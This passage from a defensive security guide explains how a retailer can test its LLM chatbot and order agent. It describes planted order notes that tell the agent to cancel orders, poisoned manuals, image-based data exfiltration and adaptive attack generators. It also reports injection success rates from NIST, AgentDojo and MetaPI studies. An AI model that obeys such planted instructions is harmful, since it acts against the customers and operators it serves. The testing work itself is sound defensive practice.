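The team should also switch off each control once in the test environment and confirm that its test then fails. A passing test covers only the route it tried, though, and a forgotten view or function may offer another. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that searches for such routes by building a graph of an agent's components, weaknesses and safeguards, then attacking along each path from an outside input to a dangerous operation. The software tried about 70 paths on five open-source coding agents, and 44 led to a real violation. A suspicious path on the retailer's map is therefore worth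 testing before anyone spends a month closing it, although one failed attack doesn't prove that the path is safe.

### Marked documents and a false manual

To test the help chatbot's permission filter, the team adds a document containing a unique, invented code to the staff procedures. A tester logs in as a customer and sends the document's text as the question, so an unfiltered search would rank that document first. The test passes if none of the document's passages reaches the LLM's input. Checking only the answer would be a weaker test, because the LLM might receive a passage and not mention it.

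The tester then repeats the question as a member of staff, who should receive the document. Two further variations test the copies that permission filters miss:

- A member of staff asks the question first and a customer asks it a minute later, in case the application reuses a cached answer.
- An editor restricts a public page to staff, and a customer asks about it straight away.

The team tests the controls against false documents on a copy of the index, so that no real customer sees the result. It invents a heater with a staff-checked safety distance of 1 metre, then uploads a manual that gives 10 centimetres. The system should hold the upload for review and highlight the changed line. Next, the team approves the manual anyway, as a careless reviewer might, and asks about the distance in 50 ways. The chatbot passes if, every time, it either gives 1 metre or refuses to answer. Finally, someone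 removes the manual while a colleague times how long the false figure takes to disappear from all passages and cached answers. The team might set a limit of 15 minutes.

A script that replaces the LLM can also test the image filter. It outputs the address of an image on a server the retailer controls, and the test passes if that server receives no request. The script should send its output in small pieces, because SearchLeak worked while the answer was still arriving.

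### A timed restoration from backup

A team can't be sure a backup works until someone has restored it. To test this, the team loads a full-size copy of the database into a test environment and then deletes that copy. Someone who didn't design the backups restores it by following the written instructions, using only passwords and keys that would survive the loss of the live system. The team measures how long it takes until a test customer can place an order and the refund records match the payment company's.

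The test passes if, for instance, restoration takes less than four hours and loses no more than ten minutes of changes. The retailer should base these limits on how long it can tolerate being closed and how many orders it could rebuild by hand. The program that pays refunds has to stay off until the comparison is finished. In a separate test, a script uses each of the agent's and the live system's accounts to try to delete the backup, and every attempt should fail.

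### Estimating how often the LLM fails

The staff version of the order agent has to read order notes, so the team tests how its LLM responds to a malicious one. The team plants a note containing an instruction to cancel the customer's other orders, asks an ordinary question about the order and records whether the LLM requests a cancellation. A request counts as a success for the attacker even if the database blocks it, because this test measures the LLM's behaviour.

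Suppose 25 attempts produce no success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* clean attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 25 attempts this gives 11.3%. In other words, an agent that obeys about one hostile note in nine would still come through 25 attempts unharmed about 5% of the time. (The 14% given earlier for 0 out of 25 is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider.) To show a rate below 1%, the team needs 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05:

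*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That means 299 clean attempts.

| Attempts | Upper bound with no success | Upper bound with one success |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 17.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

A team that wants to allow for one successful attack can plan 473 attempts instead of 299 and still show a success rate below 1%. It has to decide this in advance, because adding attempts after a successful attack until the figure looks good makes the bound meaningless. If the team rewrites the system prompt after a successful attack, it has to restart the count, since the earlier attempts tested a different system.

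The formula also assumes independent attempts. If the 299 attempts are 13 wordings, each repeated 23 times, and a given wording either always works or never does, the team has only 13 independent results. The upper bound is then 20.6%, so the team learns much more from trying new wordings than from repeating old ones.

### Why a fixed set of attacks understates the risk

Even 299 varied attempts provide little evidence about attacks unlike those in the set. An attacker can study failures and write new attacks, while the test set stays the same. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports tests of an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024). The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for that model and tried them on other tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

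NIST also repeated attacks with five different goals 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one success in 25 would be almost certain. The 80% figure suggests that some attacks hardly ever work, even when repeated many times, while others eventually succeed.

Determined people can still hijack newer models. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. Attacks found on an old or weak model are therefore a poor test of a strong one.

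The retailer can run its own tests that adapt to the results of earlier attempts. Ma and colleagues used an attacking program in which an LLM reads a ranked list of earlier attempts, suggests why they failed and writes a new one. The retailer could run a similar program against a test copy of the staff agent, then measure how well the best attacks work on sessions that the program never used. Even if the program finds no successful attack, a more skilled attacker might find one.

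### What public benchmarks measure

AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024, became the usual benchmark for prompt injection against agents. It simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging service Slack. Each case pairs a harmless request with an attacker's task hidden in data the agent reads. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains, AgentDojo then runs fixed checks on the simulated environment, for example to see whether money has moved. The main results are the share of attacks that succeed and the share of harmless requests the agent completes.

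The AgentDojo benchmark is now dated. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of its 97 user tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing new information, so the benchmark overstates the effectiveness of defences that hold the agent to its first plan. Li and colleagues also think that the developers of newer models have probably trained them on AgentDojo's standard attack. Ma and colleagues found that this attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to the model appears highly effective.

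*MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor, built by converting existing tests of agents' usefulness into injection tests. An LLM analyses a normal run, finds text that an outsider could change and chooses a goal for the attack. Another program refines the wording over up to 12 rounds. One of the converted tests simulates customer service for food delivery, shops and travel, so it is closer to the retailer's work than AgentDojo is. The table gives some of its results with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the agent's LLM.

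| Defence | Attack success rate | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 96.0% |
| Marking untrusted text (Spotlighting) | 20.0% | 92.6% |
| Removing suspected instructions with an LLM (PromptArmor) | 43.5% | 90.5% |
| Restricting the agent to a checked plan (DRIFT) | 18.8% | 83.7% |

These figures come from at most 87 attacks, so the difference between 18.8% and 20.0% is not meaningful. The high remaining attack success rates are more informative, because PromptArmor and DRIFT had both reduced the rate to nearly zero on AgentDojo.

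*MetaPI* also offers a useful rule for writing test cases, which is that a text counts as an attack only if it tries to decide something its author isn't allowed to decide. For example, a courier may report where a parcel is but may not cancel an order. An instruction to cancel in the courier's text is therefore an injection, while a false delivery status is bad data, which the retailer needs to catch by other means.

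None of these scores can replace the retailer's own tests. *MetaPI* counts an attack as successful when the LLM requests the harmful action, even if nothing carries it out, but the retailer's database would reject many such requests. An average also combines goals of very different severity. The five goals behind NIST's 57% ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom.

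Where the hostile text appears also matters. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, put identical text in either a tool's output or its description and tested 13 models on AgentDojo. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the output and 74.6% through the description. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%. Of the 78 pairs of models, 44.9% changed order between the two placements, while unrelated rankings would disagree on about half. For most models the extra risk from descriptions was small, with a median of 1.4 percentage points. At the retailer, strangers can write order notes but not tool descriptions, so a ranking based on descriptions could lead it to choose the wrong model.

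Benchmarks are still useful for drawing up a shortlist, provided the team checks both how many attacks succeed and how many harmless tasks the agent completes. On the shopping, coding and everyday tasks in *AgentDyn*, the filter PIGuard cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 53.3% to 10.0%. The retailer's own tests should include a few hundred ordinary requests and set a minimum share that the agent has to complete.

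### What to log

After an incident, the team has to work out what the LLM received, what it requested and what the other software allowed.

| What to record | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Conversation number, time and verified login | Who was asking |
| Versions of the LLM, system prompt and tool descriptions | Which system was running |
| Identifier and version of each passage or record sent to the LLM | What could have influenced the output |
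| Each tool call, the account it used and the result, including refusals | What the LLM attempted and what succeeded |
| Links and images that the filter removed | Whether someone was trying to send data out |
| The approver's name and the data on the approval screen | Who allowed the action, and on what evidence |

The team also has to match the application's log with the database's. The application should record the time and the connection's process number, which the session can't alter. A label in the database session isn't reliable for this, because SQL from the LLM could change it.

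A practice incident tests the logs. One person causes a false refund in the test environment, and a colleague tries to work out from the logs alone which text led to it. If the colleague can't do so within an hour, the logs don't record enough.

### Which signals should raise an alarm

If the help chatbot receives 10,000 questions a day and an injection detector wrongly flags 1% of them, staff will get 100 false alarms a day and soon stop reading them. The best alarms are for events that should never happen, because a single occurrence justifies waking someone. A marked document left in the retailer's live index can also trigger such an alarm, as can an invented customer whose record no real session should touch.

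| System | Signal | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help chatbot | A marked staff document reaches a customer's session | The permission filter has failed | Close the chatbot to customers at once |
| Help chatbot | The filter removes outside images from answers that share one source | The document contains instructions | Suspend the document the same day |
| Help chatbot | One account retrieves far more documents than usual | Someone is copying the collection | Slow the account and review it |
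| Help chatbot | Refusals on one subject rise suddenly | A blocker document, or a page has gone missing | Check recent changes to the index |
| Order agent | A query returns the invented customer's record | The limit of one customer per session has failed | Disable the agent's accounts at once |
| Order agent | `agent_read` connects with no matching conversation | Someone has stolen its password | Change the password at once |
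| Order agent | The database refuses several requests in one session | An attack, or a fault in a new version | End the session and read its log |
| Order agent | Refunds reach half the daily limit | Fraud, or an unusually bad day for deliveries | Ask staff to check the queue before it pays out |

The scripted tests can also check the alarms. When a script requests another customer's order, the database should refuse and the alarm should reach the right person within, say, five minutes. Dehghantanha proposes time to contain as one measure of an agent's security. The retailer can measure it in the same tests, from the first forbidden request until someone disables the account.

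### When to reopen the threat model

A threat model describes the system on the day the team wrote it. Five kinds of change should reopen it before they go live.

| Change | Example | What the team does again |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The help chatbot can look up an order's status | The blast radius, including combinations with existing abilities |
| New data source | The order agent can read product reviews | The list of who can write the text, and the tests with planted instructions |
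| New user group | Suppliers can ask the chatbot questions | The marked-document tests, with an account for the new group |
| New model version | The provider replaces the LLM | The attempts that estimate the LLM's behaviour, and the ordinary requests |
| New permission | `agent_read` can see another column | The scripted tests and the ranking of outcomes |

A change of model affects everything the team estimated, but not the scripted tests, which don't use a model. A provider may update a model without changing its name, so the retailer should ask for a fixed version where one is available. It can also run the same 50 attacks and 50 ordinary questions every day to detect changes, although a fixed set is a poor measure of risk. If the attacks have failed every day for a month and four succeed one morning, the team should repeat the full tests.

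People forget to report changes, so the team also needs ways to notice that its threat model is out of date. Suppose a developer lets the order agent read gift messages and nobody updates the diagram. That night, the comparison of permissions with the written policy shows that the agent can read six columns, but the policy allows only five. In the next test run, a code word from a test gift message also appears in the LLM's input. Either result should block the release until the team has decided whether strangers' gift messages may reach the agent.

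Neither check would detect a change in who writes to an existing source. For example, if a supplier starts letting its distributors upload manuals through its account, the retailer's permissions and software stay the same. So each row in the table of who can write the text should have a named owner, who confirms it every three months with the people concerned. An incident or near miss that matches no threat on the list is another sign that the model is out of date, and the team should find out which part of the map was wrong before adding the missing threat.
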